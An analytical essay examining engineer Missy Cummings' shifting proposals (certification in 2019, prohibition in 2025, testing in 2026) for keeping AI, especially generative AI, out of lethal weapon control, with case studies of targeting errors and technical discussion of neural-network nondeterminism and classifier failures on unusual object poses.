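# Testing AI before it controls lethal decisions: Missy Cummings' case for prohibition and certification

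## Who Missy Cummings is and the terms of the debate

Missy Cummings is an American engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who argues that AI should not control weapons unless engineers can predict when it will be wrong. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, she imagines a drone whose vision software labels a truck a tank with high confidence. The mistake may not matter on a reconnaissance flight, but it could kill the people in the truck if the drone is delivering weapons. Cummings grants that human pilots make such mistakes too, but she objects that nobody could have predicted that the software would fail on this truck. She wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 article for the magazine Technology and Society, that engineers do not know how to predict when a vision system will misidentify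 something.

The wider debate is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Campaigners for a ban say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but there is no agreed definition of that standard. In 2019, Cummings opposed a general ban and proposed strict certification instead. In 2025, she called for a prohibition on using generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) to control weapons. In 2026, she again preferred testing to outright bans, but she still opposed using chatbot technology in weapons. In *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), an interview published by Physics Today in September, she said "there has never been a worse idea" than putting large language models in charge of weapons.

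### Her career and her interests

Cummings was a naval officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999, and one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots, according to her profile at George Mason University. She first flew the A-4, in which the pilot's stick moved the control surfaces directly, and then the F-18, in which a computer translates the stick's movement into commands. She told Physics Today that in the three years she flew F-18s, an average of one person a month died, always because of some failure between human and machine, though this is her recollection and not an accident statistic. Those deaths, and airliner crashes in the same years caused by crews misunderstanding their autopilots, led her back to university to study systems engineering, the discipline of designing people, machines and procedures as one whole. She received her doctorate in 2004 and went on to be a professor at MIT and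 Duke. She moved to George Mason in 2023, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Missy Cummings Takes AI to New Heights at George Mason University* (2023), and directs the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center there. She is also a member of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain.

Much of her evidence about weapons comes from cars, and she is a participant in the argument about cars. In late 2021 she became senior safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Elon Musk called her record "extremely biased against Tesla". Bloomberg News' *Tesla Fans, Musk in Uproar as NHTSA Taps 'Biased' Safety Adviser* (2021) pointed out that she sat on the board of Veoneer, a car supplier that promoted lidar, the laser-based sensing that Musk scorned. She resigned from that board to take the government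 post. In July 2025, at a Miami trial over a fatal 2019 crash, she testified that Tesla had not done enough to stop drivers misusing its Autopilot system, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). A reader may fairly discount some of her judgments about particular companies, but the crash reports she relies on come from the companies themselves, which federal rules require to file them.

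The 2025 paper discloses that the Office of Naval Research's Science of Autonomy program funded part of the work. It also discloses that when the conference accepted the paper, Cummings was an adviser to the Privacy and Civil Liberties committee at Palantir, the company behind the US military's main AI targeting software. Neither tie helps explain her conclusion. Cummings rejects generative AI in weapons even as an "assistive tool" and wants it out of targeting as well as firing, which would cover the kind of software Palantir sells. She is not hostile to AI in general. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum written after her time at the regulator, she called demands for a ban or even a pause on AI irresponsible.

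### The steps of an attack

Whether AI "controls" a weapon depends on which part of an attack is meant. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an emerging target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. A slightly different division makes it easier to see who or what decides each step. It consists of choosing the target, finding it, identifying it, authorizing the attack, releasing the weapon and, if things change, aborting. Choosing, identifying, authorizing and releasing are lethal decisions, meaning choices that lead directly to force against people. Staff plan strikes on fixed targets at least three or four days ahead, but a strike on a target that has just appeared may have to be complete in minutes.

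Cummings said in 2019 that when the target is a fixed building, a team of people chooses it and a senior official authorizes it after consulting lawyers. Software now helps choose targets. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Anthropic's language model, Claude, became part of Maven in late 2024. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type (radar station, missile battery, senior commander) and rank them by strategic importance. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It has brought in OpenAI and others.

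Software has helped longest with finding targets. Project Maven began in 2017 to sort through drone footage, and it now scans satellite feeds for troop movements and possible targets, according to Al-Monitor's *Five things to know about Project Maven* (2026). Identification comes next, and this is the step where the truck is mistaken for a tank. Maven's models classify the objects they detect and attach a confidence score to each, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. In 2019 Cummings still described identification as a human job, because some twenty years of American spending on automatic target recognition had produced systems with too many false alarms. An officer still reviews what Maven proposes, but now starts from the software's label.

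During authorization, Air Force staff mostly check the target against the rules of engagement, the law of war and a no-strike list, and estimate the harm to civilians. Militaries make an exception for missile defence, letting systems such as the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome authorize their own launches. Even a person paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a threat and react, which can be too long against an incoming rocket.

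In most offensive strikes, a pilot or drone operator still releases the weapon, though they may have little else to do. A Palantir representative told Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, that the company's platform can send an approved target over a military data link straight to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot then only has to release the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human stays in the loop but that the system can adapt, within the law, to how far a military "wants to automate targeting". By this account, the customer's preference rather than any technical limit determines which steps humans still perform.

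A pilot can abort if civilians appear, and some weapons transmit pictures until impact, which gives operators a short time to steer them away. A fire-and-forget missile allows neither. Onboard software could in principle call off an attack, but it would first have to recognize the civilians, so the identification problem would recur at the end of the flight. After the strike, Maven can restart the sequence within minutes by reviewing damage reports and producing a new target list.

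### Which AI is at issue

Debates about "AI in weapons" often group together technologies that fail in different ways. Cummings (2026) writes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that the vast majority of AI inside weapons still consists of rules that people wrote, which she does not propose to prohibit.

| Term | Meaning | Military example | Civilian example |
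| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated system | Follows clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous sensor data | Patriot missile defence | Cruise control that holds a set speed |
| Autonomous system | Interprets an unstructured world and chooses among actions under uncertainty | Global Hawk drone, when it loses its link to its operators and lands itself at an emergency airfield | Self-driving car |
| Symbolic AI | Explicit rules and symbols that people wrote and can read | Mission rules that keep a drone inside a set area | Robot vacuum cleaner on a fixed path |
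| Neural network | Links inputs to outputs through numerical weights learned from data | Maven's models for classifying objects in imagery | Video game that estimates a player's pose from a camera |
| Generative AI | Neural networks that produce text, images or other content | Claude combined with Maven to draw up target lists | Chatbot that translates a letter |
| Agentic AI | Plans and carries out actions toward a goal without step-by-step human guidance | The Pentagon's planned "Agent Network" | Customer-service bot that issues refunds |

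The line between automated and autonomous is blurry, and most machines fall somewhere between the two. The Global Hawk is highly automated for nearly all of a flight. Cummings stretches the word "autonomous" when she applies it to the Tomahawk cruise missile. People choose the building it will hit beforehand, and the missile finds its way there by matching the ground below against stored images, without machine learning. If an autonomous weapon is one that selects its own targets, the Tomahawk does not qualify, and some of the dispute over banning autonomous weapons is about whether a ban would cover missiles like it.

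Cummings calls neural networks connectionist AI and defines them partly by their being non-deterministic, meaning that they give different outputs when run again on the same input, whereas symbolic AI always gives the same one. This is true of chatbots as people normally use them, because the program picks each next word partly at random. It is less true of image classifiers, which ordinarily give the same photograph the same label every time once training has fixed their weights. But the drone in her example can go wrong without any randomness, because it never sees the same photograph twice, and a new angle or a shadow may be enough to change the label.

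Generative AI adds a failure called hallucination, which is false or made-up output presented as fact. (Cummings also uses the word when a vision system detects an object that is not there.) A language model on its own only produces content, so it could operate a weapon only as part of an agentic system, one connected to something that moves or fires. Agentic AI does not have to contain a language model, and Cummings says self-driving cars are agentic without one, "at least for now". There is little public evidence about agentic military systems that use language models. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that the Defense Secretary's January 2026 strategy memo lists the Agent Network as a project for "AI-driven kill chain execution", which is a plan and not a record of use. Cummings found no public data on how generative AI performs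 in weapons, so she turns to cars.

### What it means to test a system's logic

A demand to test the logic of a weapon's software can mean that an engineer should read its rules, which is possible with symbolic AI. For example, a missile-defence program might treat any object as hostile if it approaches above a certain speed and sends no friendly code. An engineer can find that rule, ask what happens when an airliner's transmitter breaks, and fix the rule before anyone fires. A neural network has no such rule to find, because even though its makers can inspect every weight, no single weight represents a concept such as "tank".

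A tester can also check a system's outputs against known answers without looking inside it. If the software labels 990 of 1,000 truck photographs correctly, its error rate on photographs like those is about 1 percent. Cummings does this kind of testing herself. Her group drove cars in automatic driving mode toward an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour, a couple of hundred times, and found that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. Such a result is enough to condemn a product, but a good result is harder to use. A commander cannot tell from a 1 percent error rate which truck the software will get wrong, or whether the rate will hold once the trucks are covered in dust.

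In 2025, Cummings asks for predictions of when the errors will occur. Her moratorium would last until researchers have "successfully modeled and predicted" hallucinations and developers have real-world test facilities. She thinks eliminating hallucinations is impossible. She seems to want to know which conditions make them more likely, rather than to have a forecast for every image. For example, if a self-driving car were more likely to see things that are not there in tunnels, because of the shadows, its headlights could brighten there. The equivalent for the drone would be knowing that it confuses trucks with tanks when the sun is low, so that its operators could keep it from identifying targets then. She also wants models that predict how large an error will be. She doesn't specify how accurate any of these predictions must be before the prohibition should end.

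## What Cummings proposes: certification in 2019, prohibition in 2025, testing in 2026

Cummings based her 2019 proposal, published in Technology and Society, on human mistakes, focusing on two American attacks in which people chose the target, released the weapon and killed the wrong people. She found the campaigners' standard of "meaningful human control" too vague to help. It might mean only that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that someone watches it until impact and can call it off. She thought it more useful to ask which parts of an attack people do well and which a machine does better.

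### The Belgrade embassy and the Black Hawks

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a GPS-guided US Air Force bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The bomb went to the coordinates it was given, but the CIA had supplied the wrong ones.

In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, the agency's director, George Tenet (1999), told Congress how this happened. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply directorate. Intelligence officers had its street address but needed exact coordinates, and none of their three maps showed the building. One officer estimated the position with a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate locations, and chose a building about 300 meters from the right one. (Cummings calls the target a warehouse and puts the distance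 at about 500 yards.) Reviewers then searched their databases for nearby embassies and hospitals, but the databases still placed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Another officer suspected a mistake and phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike to say the headquarters was a block away. When he raised it again on the day of the strike, the aircraft was already on its way.

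The other case is from northern Iraq in April 1994, where American F-15 fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down. All 26 people aboard died, among them American, British, French and Turkish officers, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a different controller on the same plane was talking to the F-15s and did not know this. Cummings cites a government investigation that counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

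Cummings uses the two cases to distinguish attacks by their uncertainty. The Belgrade strike should have been a low-uncertainty attack, because the target was a building that could not move and the planners had time to check it. The F-15 pilots faced high uncertainty because they had very little time to assess an unknown, possibly hostile aircraft. Under such pressure, she writes, people in the air and on the ground stop weighing all the relevant information. In 2019 she still wanted people rather than software to keep control of high-uncertainty attacks for the time being, because computer vision was too easily confused by vehicles lying at odd angles, which are common on battlefields but rare on roads.

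For fixed targets she drew the opposite lesson, that the control that matters is the decision to approve the target, days before any pilot takes off. Tenet's testimony supports her. Satellite pictures of the embassy had shown no flags, seals or clear markings, so a pilot looking at it would probably not have known to turn back either.

### The Tomahawk and certification at two layers

Cummings thinks machines already do better than pilots against fixed targets. A pilot attacking a building has to reach the release point while watching for surface-to-air missiles, and Cummings doubts that anyone so busy and frightened exercises much judgment about the target. A Tomahawk missile can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike with a precision of meters, though each one costs about $1 million and a strike takes a great deal of planning. She calls its accuracy "much better than a pilot" but gives no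 error figures for either. In her account, such weapons go wrong only when a person enters the wrong data or picks the wrong target.

That exception has since proved important. On February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing scores of children. The New York Times (2026) reported that US military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2026) said that relying on such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed what three sources had told CNN, that officials ignored alerts in the Pentagon's own target-development software to re-verify the intelligence, for "expediency". If these accounts are right,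 the missile worked as designed and the failure was much the same as in Belgrade 27 years earlier.

Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. It has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a building or a person is a legitimate target and states the conditions under which the target remains legitimate. The decision must respect the law of armed conflict, including distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain).

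The second layer requires proof that the weapon's design enables it to find and hit the certified target "with better than human odds". Cummings says the Tomahawk meets this standard for targets that are static, well mapped and within the rules of engagement, but she admits that these are only a small percentage of targets. A weapon meant for moving or newly discovered targets would have to be proven "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying the target, reacting to unexpected events and keeping to the rules of engagement. It would also need strong protection against hacking. The manufacturer and the military service buying the weapon would both have to certify it to international standards, which did not yet exist.

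Cummings doesn't settle how much better than people a weapon must be. In one place she requires it to be "significantly" better and in others only better. She also doesn't say whether it should be compared with average pilots, the best pilots or pilots with good software of their own. These choices could decide whether a given weapon passes.

Cummings is even vaguer about the strategic layer, where both the Belgrade and Minab errors occurred. She concedes that people make mistakes at this level, but says that "the line of accountability is quite clear". Yet Tenet told Congress that no single organization or individual had caused the embassy bombing. Nobody at the CIA's review meetings asked how the officer had located the building, and later military reviewers assumed that the CIA had got it right. In such a process, the final signature shows who approved the target, but not whether anyone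 checked it. A rule requiring the approving official to confirm when someone last verified the site would apply to both cases, but Cummings does not propose one.

American weapons manufacturers, Cummings writes, are indemnified against accidents on the battlefield, so they do not pay when their products fail there. "It is this policy that should be banned", she says, above all for autonomous weapons. A company that has to pay for its weapon's mistakes has a reason to look for them before selling it. But she doesn't explain how a court would divide the blame between a manufacturer and a military unit that used the weapon in conditions it was never built for. The change also would not have helped in Belgrade or, on the reported facts, in Minab, because the weapon did not malfunction in either case.

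In 2019, Cummings opposed a general ban for three reasons. It would rule out weapons like the Tomahawk, if one accepts her broad use of the word "autonomous". It would also rule out future weapons that might make fewer mistakes than people do, which she thought commanders would have a duty to use. Finally, she argued that formal bans do not stop rogue actors. This last objection applies to certification too, since a government or militia that ignores a treaty is unlikely to submit its drones for testing.

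Two years later she was less open to weapons that choose among moving targets. In a 2021 podcast for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, she repeated that it was more ethical to let AI attack well-photographed buildings than to send a pilot. But she said AI should never choose to fire at a dynamic target, and she expected this to hold for her lifetime. She did accept software that stops an attack. After an American strike in Afghanistan on a car with children in it, she suggested that a weapon could detect children and steer itself toward a safer spot, because not firing is the safe state. She can therefore accept fallible vision software for stopping an attack while refusing it for choosing moving targets, since falsely detecting a child usually results in a missed target.

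### The prohibition of 2025

By the time Cummings wrote the NeurIPS paper, companies had begun to offer generative AI for combat. She points to the defense company Anduril, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in December 2024 to detect and respond to aerial threats. Soon afterwards, OpenAI cut off a man who had connected ChatGPT to a gun that obeyed spoken commands. Cummings also objects to commentators without technical training who wanted AI to operate with little human interference once fighting starts.

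Cummings argues that "government agencies and non-governmental organizations" should prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon, whether the software runs on the weapon or elsewhere. She does not specify which agencies or what legal form the prohibition should take. A defense ministry could write it into its purchasing rules, but a non-governmental organization cannot impose a ban on an army, so it would presumably set standards or campaign for them. "Any weapon" also includes defensive weapons, such as the anti-drone systems in the Anduril announcement. This is stricter than her position on older software, which she was willing to let fire at incoming rockets by itself.

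The paper gives several versions of the prohibition, and they differ both in what they cover and in when they would end.

| Part of the 2025 paper | What Cummings wants to keep out | What would end the prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | Generative AI that controls, directs, guides or governs any weapon | Researchers can model and predict hallucinations |
| Introduction | Generative AI that influences the control or supervision of any weapon, and then of any safety-critical system | Researchers can reliably predict hallucinations, and developers have access to real-world test facilities |
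| Discussion of readiness | Generative AI in weapons, "even as an assistive tool", and in other safety-critical systems | Models can predict which conditions make hallucinations more likely |
| Closing paragraphs | Generative AI in the control or targeting of any weapon, and in any safety-critical system | A national program tackles hallucinations, and a new science of testing and certification exists, with physical test ranges |

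Suppose that a laboratory published a reliable way of predicting hallucinations next month. By the abstract, the prohibition could end. By the closing paragraphs, it would have to continue until somebody had paid for test ranges, which Cummings says would be very expensive, and had worked out how to certify neural networks, on which she says progress has lagged for twenty years. A government that adopted the abstract would be promising much less than one that adopted the conclusion. (Read literally, the first closing condition requires only that a national program be under way. She must mean that it has to succeed, because she goes on to say that without predictive models these systems can never do without human supervision.)

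The scope widens even more than the conditions. Cummings defines a safety-critical system as one that can "directly or indirectly" cause injury or death, which would include much hospital software. For example, she counts the transcription of medical conversations as high-risk because a made-up sentence in a patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment. Keeping language models out of hospitals may be justified, but it is a different proposal from the one in her title, and she does not discuss what patients or doctors would lose.

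The word "assistive" is hard to apply to weapons. Cummings lists translation among the benign uses of generative AI at the start of the paper. Suppose a language model translates an intercepted phone call, and an analyst uses the translation to put a house on a target list. The model hasn't controlled a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it has influenced where the weapon goes, and a mistranslation could kill the people in the house. The abstract's wording would probably allow this, while the introduction and the remark about assistive tools would probably forbid it. Many current military uses are of this kind, so a workable prohibition would have to specify whether it covers them.

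Cummings argues for waiting partly because generative AI has not had the long military development that drones had. Engineers rate a technology's maturity from 1, for basic research, to 9, for a system ready for its intended use. She says generative AI is arguably at 9 for office work, but nobody has established where it stands for weapons. By her count, military drones went through 30 years of development, from 1965 to the Predator's deployment in 1995. She believes the military found and fixed the drones' faults during that time, at its own expense. Self-driving cars had four years of military research, in the form of prize competitions. Generative AI had none, and the first commercial language model came six years after the 2014 paper that she treats as its starting point.

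The comparison is suggestive, but years are a crude measure of testing, because a program can wait a decade for funding while a company can run millions of trials in a month. The 2014 starting point is also somewhat arbitrary, since that paper introduced a different technique from the one behind today's chatbots. The comparison does show that no military put generative AI through a long trial before companies began to sell it. That is a good reason to ask for a trial now, though it doesn't tell us how long the trial should last.

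Cummings sees a difficulty in her own proposal. Neural networks improve through exposure to situations their developers did not anticipate, and she considers it "likely impossible" to make a generative system ready for deployment through simulation alone. If a prohibition keeps such systems out of the real world, they may never become good enough for it to be lifted. Her solution is test ranges, where developers could expose weapons to smoke, dust and decoys without endangering civilians. Her moratorium therefore has to prohibit only use and allow research to continue.

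### Testing instead of bans in 2026

In February 2026, about two months after the conference paper with "prohibiting" in its title, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published a paper for diplomats and officials in which Cummings recommended "rigorous governance and testing protocols rather than outright bans". Much of the material is the same, including a chart that places AI systems by how unpredictable they are and how badly people could be hurt if they fail. Generative AI in weapons is in the most dangerous corner of both versions. The chart helped justify a prohibition in 2025, but in the 2026 paper Cummings warns that policymakers may be tempted to use it that way, and says that the whole chart shows why a ban on AI in weapons is impractical.

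Her main argument against a ban is that the AI in a weapon is the same AI that might run a smart home device or plan an airliner's route. This is a good reason not to ban the technology itself, but a weak one against banning a particular use, since governments allow chlorine in swimming pools and forbid it as a weapon. She also mentions poor participation in the Ottawa Convention, the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. That is a more serious objection to a treaty, but her own plan could cover the largest militaries only if the same three governments agreed to share test results.

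Under Cummings' plan, the United Nations, NATO and interested countries would form partnerships and write specific testing protocols that go beyond what she calls "vague, high-level guidelines". Countries would share the cost of physical test ranges with companies, and participants would have access to one another's data. She turns to international bodies partly because the US government has cut its own AI testing workforce. Her model is commercial aviation, where airlines shared accident reports in the 1990s and learned how crews and new automation were failing together. She acknowledges that militaries are not open about such failures, but does not explain what would persuade them to be.

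Cummings writes here that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them directly, so countries that want AI in them need "meaningful human certification", the term she used in 2019. In the conclusion, however, she asks for testing together with "meaningful human oversight". The two requests are consistent if oversight means approving the target and the conditions beforehand, as in her strategic layer. She doesn't say that this is what she means, and an official could easily take the sentence as support for keeping an operator at a screen, which she had just said would not work. She sets no pass mark in this paper either.

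### Whether the three papers agree

The most natural way to reconcile the three proposals is to treat generative AI as a special case. On this reading, weapons that follow written rules may attack fixed targets today, weapons that depend on trained vision software must first be certified, and generative AI stays out of weapons until researchers can predict its errors. The Geneva paper mostly fits this reading. In it, Cummings calls a blanket ban on AI in weapons impractical, but she still describes generative AI as "highly unsuitable" for them. She also cites both of her earlier papers without withdrawing anything in either.

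Prohibiting a weapon and requiring its certification can differ little in practice. In her 2019 article in Technology and Society, Cummings says that vision systems based on machine learning do not meet the standard "at this point in time or in the near future". An official who applied her test that year would have rejected all of them. The prohibition she proposed in 2025 has conditions for ending, one of which is a science of certification.

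Some passages don't fit this reading, though. In the 2025 paper, Cummings writes that self-driving cars' need for remote helpers makes it doubtful that weapons "should use any AI for control and targeting". Taken literally, that goes well beyond generative AI and would cover the Tomahawk, whose image matching she had called a form of computer vision. In the next sentence, she concedes that AI could succeed at "striking a building on a sunny day". By "any AI" she probably means AI built on neural networks, but in the same paper she criticizes people who use the word AI without saying which kind they mean.

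Her 2021 remarks to the Carnegie Council are harder to reconcile with her proposals. In 2019 she thought it "far too premature" to say that software would never cope with battlefield uncertainty, and certification makes sense only if some weapon might one day pass. But in 2021 she said that a safety-critical system relying on a neural net to any degree would never work as promised unless it could also reason about the world as people do, and that nobody can patch a fundamentally flawed system. If that is right, test ranges would be useful mainly for documenting failures. Yet by 2025 and 2026 she was again asking governments to build them so that the technology could mature. She may have changed her mind, or she may expect the tests to lead engineers to something other than today's networks.

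In the Geneva paper, Cummings doesn't say that her preference for testing over bans has an exception for generative AI, even though she had published a call for that exception about two months earlier. A diplomat who read only one of the two papers would think either that she opposes prohibitions (Geneva) or that she leads the call for one (NeurIPS).

Sorting AI into kinds does not fully reconcile the 2019 and 2025 proposals, because they also set different tests. In 2019 a weapon had to outperform people, whereas in 2025 researchers had to be able to predict its errors. A generative system might misidentify one vehicle in a thousand during long, realistic trials, while pilots in the same trials misidentify one in a hundred, and it might also follow the rules of engagement better than they do. If nobody could predict which vehicle it would get wrong, it would pass the 2019 test and fail the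 2025 one. Cummings could answer that trials never include everything a war will produce, so without a theory of the errors nobody can be confident that the system's advantage will last. She comes close to this in 2019, when she says that engineers cannot give strong assurances about performance in unforeseen conditions. But she never says which test should prevail when the results conflict, and a certifying body would need to know.

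A company with an unusually good system could submit it for certification and be judged on its own results, but under the 2025 moratorium it would have to wait for the whole field to learn to predict hallucinations, however well its own system performed.

Her more recent comments have been about generative AI and have not softened. In March 2026, during the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, she told the radio program Chicago's Morning Answer (*AI Dispute Between Trump Administration and Anthropic Highlights Growing Debate*) that the company's chief executive was right to warn against using current generative AI in lethal autonomous weapons. For controlling weapons, she said, "the reliability simply isn't there". In September she told Physics Today that she objected just as strongly to putting the technology inside nuclear reactors, and that people in medicine, transportation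 and defense did not appreciate how much it raises the chance of a wrong answer. She did not mention a legal prohibition or certification in that interview. She clearly opposes putting language models in charge of weapons, but she has yet to say whether she still wants governments to forbid this outright or would now rely on tests that the models cannot pass.

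## Why a neural network's wrong outputs are hard to predict

Both the certification Cummings proposed in 2019 and the moratorium she proposed in 2025 depend on engineers being able to predict when a network is likely to be wrong. She thinks they can't yet do this reliably. Her explanation is partly mistaken because it puts too much weight on randomness. But the difficulty is real, and it starts with how a network turns an input into an output.

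### From pixels to a label, and from words to a sentence

A vision network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that give each pixel's brightness and colour. The network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes the new numbers to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one score for each label on a fixed list, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages. If the scores are 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus, the percentages are about 84, 11 and 4.

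The 84 percent means only that "tank" scored well ahead of the other labels on the list. If the camera pointed at a cow, the formula would still divide 100 percent among tank, truck and bus. Only testing can show whether labels that score 84 percent are correct 84 percent of the time.

A language model does similar arithmetic, but its labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true, so the same process produces both true and false sentences.

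The programmers' code contains no rule for recognizing a tank. It specifies only how to multiply and add, and the same code could be used to sort flowers. Everything specific to tanks is in the weights, which training adjusted slightly, over and over, to reduce the errors on labelled photographs. The network might have come to rely on gun barrels, or on the muddy fields where people tend to photograph tanks. Either would give the right answers on the training photographs. The difference would appear only in a case like a truck in a muddy field, which a network relying on mud could mistake for a tank.

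### Whether the same input gives the same output

Cummings is wrong to say that all neural networks vary from run to run. A trained network is a long piece of arithmetic, and the same sums done in the same order give the same result. An operator can even turn off a chatbot's random choice of words by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the program always pick the most probable token.

Commercial services can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the company's engineers gave a Qwen language model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace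 as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The same question can get different answers because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The effect is usually invisible, but it can determine which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

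The engineers rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a popular program for running language models, also offered repeatable output.

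Hardware can also change the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of chips affect a model's output, especially for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. A tiny rounding difference early on can change the rest of the chain and its conclusion. Companies that host models also take shortcuts, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compared 103 hosted versions of freely downloadable models with copies it ran itself, and 24 of the hosted versions scored measurably worse. A certificate for a weapon would therefore have to name the chips and surrounding software as well as the model.

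This problem affects some military uses more than others. A drone that runs its own vision network on its own chip processes one image at a time, so its batch size is always one and it should give exactly the same output whenever it gets the same image. The outputs of a language model on a shared server that many analysts query at once will vary unless the server uses the slower routines.

Repeatability helps investigators after a mistake. If a drone with a fixed network labels a truck as a tank, they can replay the image, get the same label and start looking for the reason. The network was just as repeatable beforehand, but that did not help anyone foresee the error.

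### The chart of risk

In the risk chart from Cummings' 2025 paper, the vertical axis is safety-criticality, the likelihood that a failure would kill or severely injure someone. The horizontal axis is non-determinism, which she defines by how likely the AI is to give the same answer to the same input. Self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft are just below generative AI in weapons, near the top right corner. Robot vacuum cleaners are at the bottom because they are too small and slow to hurt anyone badly.

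The vertical axis makes sense, but the horizontal one measures non-determinism, which is the wrong thing to measure. If a military ran a language model at temperature zero with the Thinking Machines routines, the model would move from the right edge of the chart to the left, alongside software that follows written rules, but it would still invent just as many facts. Cummings' own examples have the same problem. She places a video game that estimates a player's pose from a camera in the bottom right corner, as highly non-deterministic, although a vision network with fixed weights ordinarily gives the same pose for the same picture. She also says that a vacuum cleaner that changes direction at random still cleans the whole floor.

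Just before presenting her chart, Cummings gives the usual definition of risk, the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its consequences. The likelihood of a wrong output would be a better horizontal axis than the one she used, which she says "more quantitative estimates of uncertainty" could replace. Generative AI in weapons would stay at the top of the chart, since vertical position depends on the harm. Nobody outside the military could say how far to the right it belongs, because there are no public data on its errors in weapons.

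A tester could also measure whether a network gives the same answer after changes that should not matter. Artificial Analysis has a test for language models that checks whether a decision stays the same when the tester reorders or rewords the options, or negates the question. An equivalent test for a drone would check whether it still identifies a truck as a truck after the camera moves a few degrees.

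### Vehicles in unusual poses

Cummings illustrated her 2019 article with pictures from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels. The researchers bought about 100 detailed 3D computer models and used the best 30. Twenty were vehicles, such as school buses, and the rest were street objects, such as traffic lights. The classifier correctly labeled ordinary views of these objects 83 percent of the time, slightly above its accuracy on real photographs.

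The researchers then placed each object at random positions and angles against a plain background, in bright, medium and dim light. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09 percent of the pictures. The researchers could sometimes cause an error by tilting an object about 8 degrees from a view the classifier had labelled correctly. In one picture, it labelled a fire truck as a fireboat with 98 percent confidence. Adding pictures of difficult poses to the training data did little to improve the classifier's accuracy on new objects of the same kinds.

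The 3 percent is not an estimate of how often a drone would be right, because the random angles included buses standing on their noses, and many objects were so far from the camera that they filled only a small part of the picture. The distribution of the errors matters more for Cummings' argument. Confident errors, in which the classifier gave a wrong label at least 70 percent confidence, were spread almost evenly over all the angles and positions, so an engineer could not have written a warning such as "unreliable beyond 40 degrees". The correct answers clustered around certain angles and close to the camera, so an operator could allow the software to identify vehicles only under those conditions, though this might exclude most vehicles on a battlefield.

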